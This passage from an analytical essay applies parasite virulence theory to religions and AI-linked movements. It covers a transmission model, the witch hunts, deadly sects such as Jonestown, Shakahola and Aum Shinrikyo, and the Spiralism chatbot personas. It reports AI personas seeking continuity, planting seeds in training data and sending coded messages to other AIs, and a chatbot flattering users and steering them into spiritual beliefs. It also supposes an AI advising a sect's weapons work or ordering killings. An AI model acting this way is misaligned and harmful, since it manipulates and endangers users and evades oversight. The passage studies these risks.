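Suppose transmission rises with the square root of the added death rate, so that β = *c*√α for some constant *c*. Quadrupling the added death rate then only doubles transmission. *R*0 peaks where the derivative of *c*√α / (μ + γ + α) with respect to α is zero. There, (μ + γ + α) / (2√α) = √α, so μ + γ + α = 2α, and therefore α = μ + γ. The parasite spreads best when it kills its hosts as fast as they would otherwise die or recover. The peak is broad, since a parasite with a quarter of that virulence, or four times as much, still reaches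 80% of the highest *R*0.

These numbers are absurd for a religion. When α equals μ + γ, half of all carriers die of what they carry. About 60% of the people who joined the Unification Church through Barker's London workshops left within two years, a rate of roughly 0.46 a year. On the square-root assumption, the church would have spread best with a doctrine that killed its members at the same rate. The assumption is wrong for churches because it makes transmission zero when nobody dies, and churches can win converts without killing anyone.

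On this analogy, how deadly a creed becomes depends on how conversions change as more followers die. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that a parasite evolves towards maximum virulence if transmission rises in proportion to virulence, and towards an intermediate level if the gains tail off. If deaths bring no new infections, the best virulence for the parasite is zero. *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2* adds that killing the host never helps a pathogen in itself, and that selection favours it only as a side effect of spreading. Martyrs have inspired people to join religions, but Dawkins noted that suicide in the service of a faith may also repel possible converts or earn their contempt. Nobody seems to have measured how followers' deaths affect conversion to any religion.

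Some of the model's predictions don't need exact numbers. In the square-root case, the best α rises with γ, because a creed loses less by killing believers who would soon have left anyway. If AI made believers less likely to leave, as Barnes expected, selection would favour less deadly creeds. Biologists have tested a close equivalent by raising the rate at which hosts die of other causes. According to Cressler and colleagues, several experiments produced more virulent parasites, as predicted, but one produced less virulent ones.

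The model also predicts that a creed will be deadlier while it is new. *R*0 counts all the converts a believer ever makes, however long that takes, but while most people have yet to meet a creed, the version that grows fastest will dominate. With β = *c*√α, growth is fastest when α = *c*²/4, which equals (μ + γ) times the square of the highest possible *R*0. If that maximum were two converts per believer, the fastest-growing version would be four times as deadly as the version with the highest *R*0. The biological models that Cressler and colleagues reviewed consistently show higher virulence early in an epidemic. In one experiment on a virus that infects bacteria, a strain that spread mostly by bursting its hosts dominated at first, but a strain that mostly stayed in the hosts' DNA and passed to their descendants took over later, when few uninfected bacteria remained.

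Even in biology, the evidence for the trade-off is incomplete. *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission* (Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of many studies and found strong support for the idea that faster-multiplying parasites both harm their hosts more and spread more. It could not establish whether the gains in spread tail off, and there was too little data to test two of the theory's other core relationships. Because of these gaps, we can use the theory to decide what to look for in religions, but not to make forecasts about them.

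### Which deaths the model limits

In *The Parasitic Meme*, the philosopher Colin McGinn made the common argument that a parasitic meme must be fairly benign because a parasite needs its host. This is right about creeds that kill their carriers early and spread only through living ones. The Peoples Temple, as Dawkins observed, became extinct when its leader had most of its members killed at Jonestown. But its extinction came too late to prevent those deaths. Selection removes a doctrine from later generations, which doesn't stop a movement that has grown large for other reasons from turning deadly once.

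A lethal belief can also spread widely if the deaths come late. Dawkins noted that a computer virus that destroys every machine immediately won't get far, while one that activates on a set date can do any amount of damage, because it has already spread. In the model, a death that comes after a believer has finished recruiting has no effect on *R*0. A creed could be mild for twenty years and then call for sacrifice, and nothing in its earlier growth would have selected against that.

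The equation leaves out outsiders' deaths because α counts only deaths among believers. Killing outsiders can still slow a creed's spread, since it removes possible converts and invites retaliation, which raises the believers' death rate. But a creed that grows by conquest can gain far more than it loses. Nearly all the dead in the largest historical cases were outsiders, so the model predicts little limit on the kind of killing that matters most for mass death.

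A creed that spreads through texts can also outlive the people who hold it. Biologists have a corresponding hypothesis that if a germ can survive for years in soil or water, its host's death harms it less, so it should evolve to be deadlier. They call this the Curse of the Pharaoh, after the death of Lord Carnarvon, who had entered Tutankhamun's tomb. Cressler and colleagues report that the first mathematical models supported the hypothesis only during epidemics, but later ones supported it more widely, for example when a parasite spreads both directly and through the environment. The evidence is mostly correlational. Among 16 human respiratory pathogens, those that survive longest outside the body, such as the ones that cause smallpox and tuberculosis, kill a larger share of patients. Among 16 viruses that infect bacteria, however, the more virulent ones survived less well outside their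 hosts.

A book of scripture can survive its readers far longer than smallpox can survive on a blanket. This removes a restraint on harm, because the text can keep spreading after its readers die. But their deaths help it spread only if they bring it more readers.

The prediction with the strongest experimental support is that parasites become less harmful when they rely more on passing from parent to offspring, because they then need hosts that live long enough to breed. Experiments that favour spread between unrelated hosts make parasites more harmful. Parasites also tend to evolve to do more harm in populations that mix freely, since a deadly strain in an isolated group soon runs out of hosts. By analogy, a creed that parents hand down in separate villages should harm its members less than one that strangers pick up online, which is how an AI-founded religion would start.

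### The European witch hunts

Historians usually estimate that 40,000 to 60,000 people were executed for witchcraft in Europe between about 1430 and 1750. The witch hunts are the most detailed test so far of the claim that a belief can spread like a parasite. They also matter because the people who carried them out seem to have gained little.

*‘Viral’ Hunts?* (Hofhuis and Boudry, 2019) describes a combination of ideas about witches that took shape in the western Alps in the fifteenth century and was more dangerous than the older fear of harmful magic. Witches were now believed to have made a pact with the Devil, usually through sex, and to meet at night gatherings called sabbats, to which they could fly from far away. Because the crime was considered secret and exceptionally serious, courts could set aside the normal limits on torture. Together, these ideas kept a hunt going, because the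 sabbat implied that every witch knew other witches, torture produced their names, and belief in flight let accusations spread to other towns. If each prisoner named two people not yet arrested, and the court tortured them too, the number of new prisoners would double with every round.

Something like this happened in and around Trier, in western Germany, in the years around 1590. After a long spell of bad weather, rumours of witchcraft spread through the countryside, and a boy confessed that he had seen townspeople at a sabbat. Earlier inquisitors had usually been satisfied when a suspect named up to 20 accomplices, but one suspect here named 60. Courts burned hundreds of people, including Dietrich Flade, the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials.

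The witch trials badly damaged Trier, and people there still wrote about them with anguish decades later. But the ideas behind the trials spread, because a hunt that large was news. Sermons and news sheets reported it across Germany, and Peter Binsfeld, a bishop who had taken part, wrote a manual on prosecuting witches that became a standard work. Officials elsewhere began to expect huge sabbats, take children's testimony seriously and accept weaker proof. Large hunts followed in Bamberg, Würzburg and other cities. In the province of Holland, people who pictured a sabbat at all imagined a small dance nearby with a few witches. Trials there rarely led to more than a few executions and attracted less attention.

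Hofhuis and Boudry infer that nobody designed this system. Ideas about witches varied from place to place, the versions that happened to cause large hunts got the most publicity, and later hunters built on those. Their best evidence is the career of Heinrich Kramer, a friar who tried to design a witch hunt. His *Hammer of Witches* (1487) barely mentioned the sabbat, the idea that later multiplied accusations the most, and a long lull in trials followed its publication.

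Other explanations of the witch hunts are that someone benefited from them, or that some pressure made people look for culprits. The British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper argued that Catholics and Protestants found witch-hunting useful in their struggle with each other, which would explain why the trials intensified with the religious wars of the 1560s. Hofhuis and Boudry reply that Catholics often burned other Catholics, and that hunts started and stopped too erratically to be part of a campaign. Greed explains little, since trials were expensive and the persecutors rarely got the victims' property. Misogyny shaped the belief in witches, but about a quarter of the victims were men. Cold weather ruined harvests and gave people a reason to look for someone to blame, as at Trier. But Holland went through the same cold century with far smaller trials, so weather may help explain when a hunt began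 but not how large it became.

The courts are a more serious rival explanation. The Parlement of Paris, the high court for much of northern France, heard appeals from people convicted of witchcraft and overturned most of the death sentences, although its judges lived among people who feared witches as much as Germans did. This suggests legal procedure determined how many people died. Hofhuis and Boudry can accept this, because they count the rules on torture and proof as part of the belief that spread. But including the courts' rules in the viral account makes it harder to test, because evidence that courts mattered can no longer count against it.

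Years earlier, the philosopher Mary Midgley had used the witch hunts to argue that memes explain nothing and that one has to study what people intended. An official who read Binsfeld, became frightened and copied Trier's methods did so because he thought they worked, and we can understand his actions without a mind virus. The viral account adds the claim that the ideas most likely to start a large hunt accumulated over the whole series of hunts. Historians could check this by dating when each idea reached each town and comparing the trials that followed. Hofhuis and Boudry argue instead from selected cases, which also differed in their courts, politics and religion. Their account plausibly explains how the belief became so dangerous, but the courts probably explain more about where people were killed.

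The witch hunts fit the virulence model fairly well. The people killed were those whom believers accused, and for a long time the believers themselves were fairly safe, so the deaths did little to slow the belief's spread. That changed when chains of accusation grew long enough to reach judges and other members of the elite. Resistance grew after the worst hunts of the early seventeenth century, trials became milder from the 1630s, and towns that had been through one large hunt seldom had another. Hofhuis and Boudry loosely compare this to immunity. The hunts disappeared about three centuries after the first trials.

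### Predictions for AI personas

The forum post *Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the theory to Spiralism. Lopez had treated the chatbot persona as the parasite, but *Persona Parasitology* argues that the parasite is the pattern of ideas and text that passes between people and models, and that the persona is only a symptom. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind, or in real distress, while the pattern that produced it spreads at the user's expense, and judging personas by how nice they seem would miss this.

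The post predicts different levels of harm for different routes of spread.

| Route | Predicted harm to users | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A long private relationship | Low | The user has to stay well enough to keep talking |
| A user who posts to recruit others | Higher | The user only has to function long enough to post |
| Text that enters the training data of later models | Higher still | The text remains whatever happens to the user |
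| Messages between AIs | No limit from selection | Spread no longer depends on people |

The second row has the weakest support in biology. The post compares a user who recruits others to a vector, a carrier such as a mosquito that takes a parasite from one host to another. An early theory predicted that diseases spread by vectors would be deadlier, but Cressler and colleagues report that later mathematical work found this untrue in general. The post also says that an obviously unwell recruiter is less convincing, although a dramatic breakdown might attract attention.

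It makes four predictions from this. First, distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to one route or one kind of user. Second, the features that help a pattern spread, such as seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and planting seeds, should persist across models, while the spirals and alchemical symbols change or disappear. Third, if companies suppress these personas, subtler ones should replace them within months. Fourth, cases should divide into the nearly harmless and the severe, with fewer in between. The author was least sure of this fourth prediction.

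As a test of the first prediction, the post proposed that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, with the same behaviour, imagery and kind of user, that would be evidence against strong selection. Personas that each used several routes would also count against the theory. According to the post, a small phenomenon might go through too few generations for strains to appear, but the theory would then be of little use for prediction.

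As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such a check. The existing evidence leans against the theory. The pairs Lopez described in 2025 often combined a private romance with forum posts, manifestos meant for training data and sometimes coded messages to other AIs, rather than specialising in one route. Those pairs predate the test period, so they don't settle the matter. Spiritual apps now cater for believers in past lives, star ancestry and higher selves, but people designed those differences to attract customers. No camouflaged successor to Spiralism has come to light since OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though a well-camouflaged one would be hard to find.

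A commenter on *Persona Parasitology* offered a simpler explanation. Training had rewarded GPT-4o for replies that users liked, some users liked vague spiritual talk, and the model learned to steer them towards it. On this view, seeds and spores mostly did not spread Spiralism, and new cases stopped appearing at scale once the model was gone. This fits the evidence that the chatbot converted most Spiralists without a seed. If believers convert hardly anyone, β is close to zero and *R*0 is well below one, so there are no long chains of transmission for selection to act on. Spiralism's harm would then depend on how OpenAI trained its model, and the trade-off would be of little use in predicting that harm.

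That could change if people ran such personas on models that no company can withdraw, or if AI agents began passing them to one another. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could work out which message would persuade people without waiting for selection to find it. The post's author replied that human cultures have mostly improved by keeping what happened to work, often without anyone knowing why, and tentatively expected the same of AI. Deliberate design would make the biological predictions less reliable, because a designer who wanted deaths could write a creed that led to them even if they slowed its spread.

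For creeds that do pass from person to person, the theory implies that some safety measures could backfire. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a cancer-causing infection of chickens, keep the birds alive without stopping them from infecting others, so strains that would once have killed their hosts too quickly to spread now persist in vaccinated flocks. A company that trained its chatbot to protect users in crisis but left it free to recruit could in principle allow a harsher doctrine to persist in the same way. Measures that block transmission do not have this effect in the basic models. *Persona Parasitology* recommends one such measure, filtering Spiralist text out of training data, but this would not affect themes that models produce without having been trained on that text.

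## Small sects that killed their members or attacked outsiders

A doctrine that kills its followers may not last, but several have lasted long enough to kill hundreds of people. The table shows the six best-known cases since the 1970s. Five of the groups killed mainly their own members, while the sixth, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, wanted to kill very large numbers of outsiders.

| Movement | Years of the deaths | Deaths | Members |
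|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple (Jonestown, Guyana) | 1978 | 918 | 3,000 to 5,000, about 1,000 of them at Jonestown |
| Aum Shinrikyo (Japan) | 1989 to 1995 | At least 26 | Almost 50,000 |
| Order of the Solar Temple (Switzerland, France, Quebec) | 1994 to 1997 | 74 | Over 400 at its height |
| Heaven's Gate (California) | 1997 | 39 | About 40 at the end |
| Movement for the Restoration of the Ten Commandments (Uganda) | 2000 | More than 700, disputed | Perhaps 5,000 |
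| Good News International Church (Shakahola, Kenya) | 2021 to 2023 | Over 400 | Unknown |

Together these groups killed about 2,200 people, less than a quarter of the 10,000 that would count as mass death. The membership figures are rough, but the larger groups lost a smaller share of their members. Nearly everyone in Heaven's Gate died. The Solar Temple and the Ugandan movement each lost around one member in six or seven, and at that rate a sect would need 60,000 to 70,000 members for 10,000 of them to die. Jonestown lost nine in ten of its residents, and at that rate a settlement would need about 11,000 people for 10,000 to die.

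### Jonestown

Jim Jones founded the Peoples Temple, a racially mixed church with a socialist message, in Indianapolis in 1955 and later moved it to California. In 1974 the church began building a settlement, Jonestown, in the jungle of Guyana, about seven miles from the small town of Port Kaituma. Many members moved there in 1977, when former members were telling American journalists about beatings and fraud. According to New World Encyclopedia, most of the people at Jonestown had lived there for less than a year when the settlement ended.

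The move made it very hard to leave. Residents had given up their homes and savings, and the Temple kept their passports and read their mail. Jones talked to them over loudspeakers for hours and was their main source of news. Anyone who wanted to leave would have had to cross jungle, often without their child or spouse. One member, Deborah Layton Blakey, escaped in 1978 with help from the American embassy. She warned diplomats that the Temple was preparing for mass suicide and would murder those who resisted, but they did little.

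Jones also made his followers rehearse their deaths. Defectors quoted in Time's *Cult of Death* described "white nights", when loudspeakers woke everyone and called them to the central pavilion. Jones lectured them on the beauty of dying, then had them line up for a drink he said was poison. After they drank it, he told them that it was harmless and they had passed a test of loyalty.

Residents could argue with Jones up to a point. *Edith Roller* (Roller, 1978), a resident's diary available online, describes a long meeting in February 1978 at which people debated "revolutionary suicide". Roller proposed in writing that the young people go and fight for a revolution in Africa instead, and a few others made similar suggestions. These meetings probably made the idea of dying together familiar and showed Jones who was likely to object. After several false alarms, some residents may also have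 doubted that the last one was real.

US congressman Leo Ryan arrived at Jonestown on 17 November 1978 with reporters and relatives of members to investigate reports of abuse. The next day, some residents asked to leave with him. Temple gunmen followed them to the airstrip at Port Kaituma and killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the departing members. Moore (1985) argued in *The Last To Die* that Jones had planned the attack and had sent one man to destroy Ryan's plane in the air. The visit triggered the mass deaths at Jonestown, but members had discussed and planned them for years.

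That evening, Jones told the residents that soldiers would come for them and that they had to die first. San Diego State University's *1978*, part of an online archive about the Temple, lists 909 deaths in Jonestown, including 304 people under 18. Four more members died in Georgetown, the capital. The total was 918, including the five dead at the airstrip.

### How much of Jonestown was force

A third of the people who died at Jonestown were too young to consent. *The Controversies about Peoples Temple and Jonestown* (2014) recounts that parents gave the poison to their children before taking it themselves. Members also injected some victims. The children were murdered by any ordinary standard, and many of the old and sick probably were too.

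The dispute is about whether the other 600 or so were murdered too. San Diego State University's *Was it murder or suicide?* argues that most of them were. Two survivors, Stanley Clayton and Tim Carter, described a cordon of guards with shotguns and crossbows that only the quickest could get through. An American soldier who helped remove the bodies reported many bullet and crossbow wounds. But according to *The Forensic Investigation of Jonestown Conducted by Dr. Leslie Mootoo*, the Guyanese pathologist and the police commissioner testified that they had seen external wounds on only two bodies, those of Jones and a nurse, Annie Moore. A lack of wounds wouldn't rule out murder, since guards could have kept people from running without firing.

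Catherine Wessinger, an American scholar of religion, disagreed, pointing out that able-bodied adults could have escaped, that some did, and that the deaths required the cooperation of the rest. Only one person, Christine Miller, is known to have argued against Jones in public that evening, and others in the crowd shouted her down.

The order of the deaths also put pressure on parents, who had much less to live for once they had helped to kill their children. Late in a tape recording of the meeting, Jones asks people to bring the vat of poison "so the adults can begin". San Diego State University's *The Sacrament of Suicide*, written by Annie Moore's sister, suggests that the children were already dead by then.

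Force cannot explain all the deaths, because the guards and nurses also died and nobody was left to force them. Jones had persuaded at least these people, perhaps a few dozen, and the number of adults who died willingly could be anywhere from that to nearly 600. A leader who wants a massacre therefore only has to convince enough people to control the others, provided they are all in the same place.

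### Deaths without guards

Heaven's Gate is the clearest case of persuasion without force. Marshall Applewhite and Bonnie Nettles started the group in the early 1970s and taught that disciplined followers could leave their bodies for a higher, extraterrestrial level of existence. Members gave up sex, their own money and contact with their families. In March 1997, when the comet Hale-Bopp appeared, Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego, believing that a spacecraft was travelling behind the comet. They died in groups over several days, and the later groups went ahead even after tidying up after the earlier deaths. No guards kept them there, and other members had left freely over the years.

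Heaven's Gate designed websites for a living and advertised its beliefs online in the mid-1990s. Most replies ridiculed it, which the group took as a sign that its time on Earth was nearly over. It gained very few recruits online. Most of the 39 who died had lived together for years, many for two decades, and the less committed members had already left. A chatbot could easily write a similar doctrine, but nobody has shown that private conversation can have the same effect on people as twenty years of communal life.

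The Order of the Solar Temple mixed suicide with murder. Its leaders, Joseph Di Mambro and Luc Jouret, taught their mostly prosperous, educated members that they would travel to the star Sirius after death. In October 1994, 53 people died in Switzerland and Quebec, including a baby whom Di Mambro had called the Antichrist. By a common reconstruction, only about 15 clearly killed themselves. Other members killed the rest, some of whom they regarded as traitors and some of whom may have agreed to the journey without knowing when it would start. By then, Di Mambro was ill, members were leaving and asking for their money back, and his son had exposed the tricks behind the visions at the group's ceremonies.

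Both leaders died in 1994, but sixteen more people died in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997. More than a quarter of the Solar Temple's deaths happened with no leader to order them. This is the best historical evidence that people can keep dying for a belief after its source has gone. The same might happen with an AI-founded religion after the company shut down the chatbot. But the 21 people who died later had known one another for years and died in groups. Before the last deaths, three teenagers told their parents they did not want to die, and the adults let them leave.

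Much less is known about the Ugandan movement, partly because so few members survived to describe it. Its leaders, among them Credonia Mwerinde and Joseph Kibweteere, reported visions of the Virgin Mary and demanded strict obedience to the Ten Commandments. Members sold their possessions and spoke as little as possible, for fear of bearing false witness. The leaders taught that the world would end at the end of 1999. When it didn't, members reportedly began to ask for their property back. On 17 March 2000, several hundred people died in a fire at the movement's church in Kanungu. The police first thought it was a mass suicide. They began to treat the deaths as murder after finding hundreds more bodies, some with signs of violence, buried at houses the movement used.

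Many of the bodies were never identified, and counts of them differed. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to about 1,000, and allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) gives more than 700. The leaders may have died in the fire or escaped. Most of the victims probably didn't choose to die, so the deaths show little about what persuasion alone can do.

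### Shakahola

The Kenyan case is the most recent, and the best documented after Jonestown. Paul Mackenzie, a former taxi driver, founded the Good News International Church in the coastal town of Malindi in 2003. He preached against schools, hospitals and government. After several arrests, he closed the church in 2019 and moved his followers inland to Shakahola, a remote forest.

The Kenyan Senate's *final report ad hoc committee on shakahola* describes how he drew people to Shakahola. He offered land for as little as 2,000 shillings an acre, roughly $20 or less, and most people came during the Covid-19 pandemic, when he said the world was ending. Local people knew his teachings and disliked them, so he recruited elsewhere. In Vihiga County, on the other side of the country, the church had no building, but its agents arranged the journey. When a mother in neighbouring Kisumu County told her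 son's friends to meet at their church instead of her house, they answered that they themselves were the church. A father in Vihiga told the senators that his son had refused to go to hospital when he was ill, and another Kisumu mother said that her son had refused to eat.

Mackenzie did much of his preaching at a distance. Kenya's national human rights commission, KNCHR, found that he had a television company and a YouTube channel with 677 videos and over 7,000 subscribers. The Senate report adds that he had taken ideas, mostly through the internet, from Dave and Sherry Mackay, who led a group in Australia. This is about as close as the record comes to a deadly doctrine that spread through television and the internet, but the deaths came only after followers had moved to the forest.

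Once there, they burned their identity cards and took new names. The nearest village was 16 kilometres away, and the site had no phone coverage. Mackenzie told them to fast until they died and met Jesus. Children were to go first, then women, then men, and he and his family would go last, in August 2023. Guards known as "enforcers" dug the graves. They did not have to fast, and cooked meals nearby. Survivors said the enforcers strangled or clubbed people who ate or tried to escape. Autopsies broadly support this, showing that most of the victims had starved but some had been strangled or beaten.

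The authorities missed many chances to stop it. People had reported Mackenzie to the police since 2017. In November 2022 a former follower wrote on a social media page about what was happening in the forest, and the police reprimanded the people who ran the page. In March 2023 a court released Mackenzie on bail over the deaths of two children. The Standard's *Report reveals how Makenzi's deceptive tactics lured followers* (2023) reported the senators' finding that he then intensified the orders to starve. That month Francis Wanje, a teacher, went into the forest to look for his grandchildren. Two policemen his party had hired turned back in fear, but he found one boy alive, and the boy showed them the fresh graves of his two brothers. The rescue led to the arrests and the exhumations.

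Searchers had recovered 428 bodies by October 2023, and the Senate's total of 429 includes a suspect who died in custody. KNCHR listed over 600 people as missing, some of whom may be among the unidentified bodies. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the commission later counted 448 deaths.

The trials are still going on. CBS News' *Starvation cult leader found guilty of murder of 190 children, 1 adult* (2026) reported that a court in Mombasa convicted Mackenzie and his associates in October 2026 of murdering 191 people. He received 200 years in prison in early November. Inquisitr's *Kenyan court convicts Paul Mackenzie of manslaughter in 123 deaths* (2026) reported that another court convicted him of child cruelty and assault on 25 November, but acquitted him of child torture. Two days later, in a third verdict, a magistrate found Mackenzie, his wife and 28 others guilty of the manslaughter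 of 123 adult followers. The magistrate acquitted 60 defendants, and prosecutors say they will appeal. Mackenzie's lawyers are appealing too. *Kenya cult leader found guilty of manslaughter of over 100 followers* (Musambi, 2026) reported that he would be sentenced in December on charges of child cruelty and radicalisation.

The lawyers have argued over whether the deaths were suicide or killing, a question that also divides writers on Jonestown. Mackenzie says he forced nobody to fast, and a defence lawyer asked why one person should answer for "the individual choices of others". The court called the children's deaths murder and the adults' deaths manslaughter, the latter because Mackenzie had given the orders, chosen the sequence and sent people to secluded places to carry them out.

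*Protected Witness Tells Court Mackenzie Ordered Her to Begin Fasting From Prison* (Kamau 2026) reports that a witness in a separate trial said Mackenzie told her over the phone to start fasting while he was in a maximum-security prison. If this is true, he could give a deadly order without being present, and a chatbot can also talk on a phone. But she says the call came only after another of the accused had persuaded her family in person to leave home for a new site at Kwa Binzaro.

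### Aum Shinrikyo

Of these sects, Aum Shinrikyo came closest to having the means for mass killing. Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, started it in 1984 as a meditation group of 15 people. By the mid-1990s it had almost 50,000 members, most of them in Russia. Full-time members gave it everything they owned, and it ran businesses that included a chain of discount computer shops. Estimates of its wealth range from a few hundred million dollars to over a billion.

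Aum Shinrikyo also attracted graduates of Japan's best universities. Its senior members included a chemist, a virologist, an astrophysicist and a heart surgeon. Many had found ordinary careers unfulfilling, and Asahara offered them spiritual progress, well-funded laboratories and almost no outside supervision.

Asahara drew on Buddhism, Hinduism, the Book of Revelation and Nostradamus to predict a final war that only his followers would survive. At first they were supposed to prevent or at least limit it through meditation. Later he told them to arm for it and promised that they would be a superior race afterwards. He also taught that a spiritually advanced person could do someone a favour by killing them, because death kept the victim from accumulating more bad karma.

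Aum's early killings were meant to protect the group and had little to do with Armageddon. According to the Kenyan Senate's report, which reviewed Aum as a precedent, a young man died during a harsh initiation in 1988. The next year, members killed a follower who had seen the death and wanted to leave. Later in 1989, on Asahara's orders, they killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who was investigating Aum for members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In June 1994, they killed seven people by releasing nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule against the group in a land dispute.

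On 20 March 1995, Aum members released the same kind of gas on the Tokyo subway. They had learned that the police were about to raid the group and prepared the attack in a couple of days to disrupt the raids. Twelve people died and thousands sought treatment. Two of the wounded died years later, which raised the toll to 14. By then, one more victim of the Matsumoto attack had also died. Asahara had spoken of a war that would kill most of humanity. Aum's biological weapons programme caused no confirmed deaths.

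The optimistic reading of this record is that mass killing is difficult even for a rich sect with scientists, years to work and police who long left it alone. Aum was also badly run because of the kind of group it was. Asahara promoted people for their devotion and changed his plans often, and his subordinates had good reason not to tell him about failures. A sect strict enough to get its members to commit murder may usually be bad at the honest criticism that technical work depends on.

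On a pessimistic reading, Aum failed partly because it lacked expertise and patience, and AI can supply both. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study of its weapons programmes. They compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most but not all chambers are empty. A later group might make fewer mistakes with an expert AI adviser that was always available, would not defect and could not be intimidated by the guru. It might also need fewer scientists, so a sect of a few hundred could attempt what took Aum thousands of members and a great deal of money.

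How much AI would help depends on the weapon, the skills people still have to learn by hand, whether models refuse, and how honest they are. A chatbot that flattered its users, as GPT-4o did, might have told Asahara that his plans were brilliant, which everyone else was already telling him. On balance, the pessimistic reading seems stronger, because the optimistic one assumes that a single group will still be typical after the tools have changed.

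Aum also survived after its leader could no longer run it. Police arrested over 200 members and caught Asahara in May 1995, yet about 700 core followers stayed loyal and kept recruiting. Japan executed him and twelve other members in July 2018. The group still exists under the name Aleph, and the authorities watch it closely.

### How few new movements turn violent

Scholars of religion put the number of new religious movements in the thousands, and nearly all of these movements have killed nobody. Nobody has a complete list of the movements or of the violent ones, so the exact share that become violent is unknown. If, for example, 3,000 movements had appeared since 1970 and 15 had killed ten or more people, the share would be 0.5 percent. In *Cults, Religion, and Violence* (2002), the scholars David Bromley and Gordon Melton argued that a few spectacular cases had led the public to expect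 violence from groups that were no more prone to it than many established institutions.

An apocalyptic doctrine alone is a poor sign that a group will turn violent. *Millennium, Messiahs, and Mayhem* (1997), a collection of studies edited by Thomas Robbins and Susan Palmer, shows that groups expecting the end of the world are common and mostly peaceful. People who think God will end the world have little reason to use violence to bring that about. Jehovah's Witnesses and Seventh-day Adventists have expected the end peacefully for well over a century.

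Researchers therefore look at how a group is organised and how outsiders treat it. Robbins, who also worked on this with the psychologist Dick Anthony, separated internal causes from external ones. The internal causes include a community that has cut itself off and a leader whose authority rests on charisma, with no board or tradition to restrain him. The external causes are hostile relatives, journalists, courts and police.

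In *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), Wessinger classed Jonestown, the Solar Temple, Heaven's Gate and Aum as fragile groups. She argued that each group valued its goal above life, came to believe it was failing because of internal trouble, outside opposition or both, and used violence to save the goal. Jonestown's members, for example, had come to build a model society, then watched residents leave with a congressman. She distinguished fragile groups from those that outsiders attacked, such as the Branch Davidians near Waco, Texas, where about 80 members died in 1993 during and after an FBI siege, and from revolutionary movements that set out to overthrow governments.

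In the sequence Bromley described, tension turns into open conflict, each side takes the other's actions as proof of bad intentions, and people who might have mediated drop out. Eventually one or both sides find the situation intolerable, and the group may then fight or leave, sometimes through death. In his account the authorities can make things worse, so a careful response is important. But leaving such groups alone is not a safe general rule. At Shakahola, Kenyan officials did too little for six years, and hundreds of people died.

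These theories explain past cases better than they predict new ones. Scholars based them mostly on groups that had already turned violent, and many peaceful groups also have a charismatic leader, a remote home and angry relatives. Suppose every violent group had these features and only one peaceful group in ten did. If 0.5% of all groups turned violent, a group with these features would have only about a 5% chance of turning violent.

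Most of these sects existed for about a decade or more before their mass killings or suicides. The Peoples Temple was 23 years old when it destroyed itself. Heaven's Gate took over two decades, Mackenzie's church about 18 years, and the Solar Temple and the Ugandan movement roughly ten each. Aum killed within five years of its founding but did not attack a city until it was ten. The AI-linked movements Spiralism and The Architect date from 2025, so their lack of violence so far is only weak evidence that they are safe.

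### What a chatbot could supply

The conditions behind these deaths fall into ones that language can produce and ones that need bodies, land or weapons.

| Condition | What a chatbot could do | What still needs people or a place |
|---|---|---|
| A doctrine that makes death a passage or killing a duty | Write it and adapt it to each follower | Nothing |
| Trust in one authority | Build it over months of private talk | Fellow members who visibly obey |
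| Recruits from far away | Talk to them at any hour | Someone to meet, move and house them |
| Isolation | Encourage them to drop friends and family | Land, transport and control of the exits |
| Rehearsals | Set tests of loyalty | A crowd that takes part and notices who refuses |
| A sense of siege | Describe every setback as persecution | Usually some real opposition |
| Killing those who refuse | Give the order | Guards, or parents with power over a child |

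Of the factors in the table, the chatbot does best on those that Heaven's Gate depended on, which had the second-lowest death toll of the six groups. It does worse on the factors that account for most of the deaths at Jonestown and Shakahola. Children were a third of the victims at Jonestown and a large share at Shakahola, and they died because adults had physical power over them. A parent alone at home with a chatbot has that power too, so one convert could lead to several deaths, but neighbours, teachers and relatives would be far closer than they were at Jonestown or Shakahola.

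Isolation is a particular problem for an AI leader. Shakahola had no phone coverage, which helped Mackenzie by stopping followers from calling their families, but it would also have cut them off from a chatbot. An AI could run on a computer at the site, or be reached through a connection that only trusted members could use, but someone would have to set that up and guard it. The sect would then have human leaders, even if it claimed that the AI gave the orders.

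A human leader who uses AI could fill in every row of the table. The AI could talk to hundreds of recruits at once, answer their doubts and tell him who was wavering, which Jones had to learn from informers and white nights. This would make it easier to run a larger settlement, and these groups' small size kept their death tolls far below 10,000. But AI would not help hide the settlement. Jonestown, with about 1,000 residents, drew a visit from a congressman, and a settlement of 11,000 would have far more relatives asking where their family members had gone.

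Sects like these have turned violent when they thought their purpose was about to fail, often because the leader was ill or the police were coming. People who worship a chatbot might face a new threat of this kind if the company announced that it was going to switch the chatbot off. OpenAI has made such an announcement twice about GPT-4o, and users responded with grief, petitions and angry posts. But these users were scattered, most of them did not worship the chatbot, and they had no leader to tell them what to do about losing it.

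## Movements that raised armies or took over states

The deadliest new religion on record is the Taiping movement, which fought a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864. Historians commonly estimate that 20 to 30 million people died, about 10,000 times as many as died in all six sects from Jonestown to Shakahola. The movement began with one man's visions and a Christian pamphlet. Within ten years it had a capital, a government and an army of several hundred thousand.

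### Hong Xiuquan and the God Worshippers

Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher from near Canton in southern China, failed the civil service examination for the third time in 1837. He then fell ill and had visions in which an old man with a golden beard gave him a sword to kill demons. He already owned a Christian pamphlet that someone had handed him in Canton, but he had barely looked at it. He read it properly in 1843, after failing the examination a fourth time, and concluded that the old man was God and that he himself was the younger brother of Jesus.

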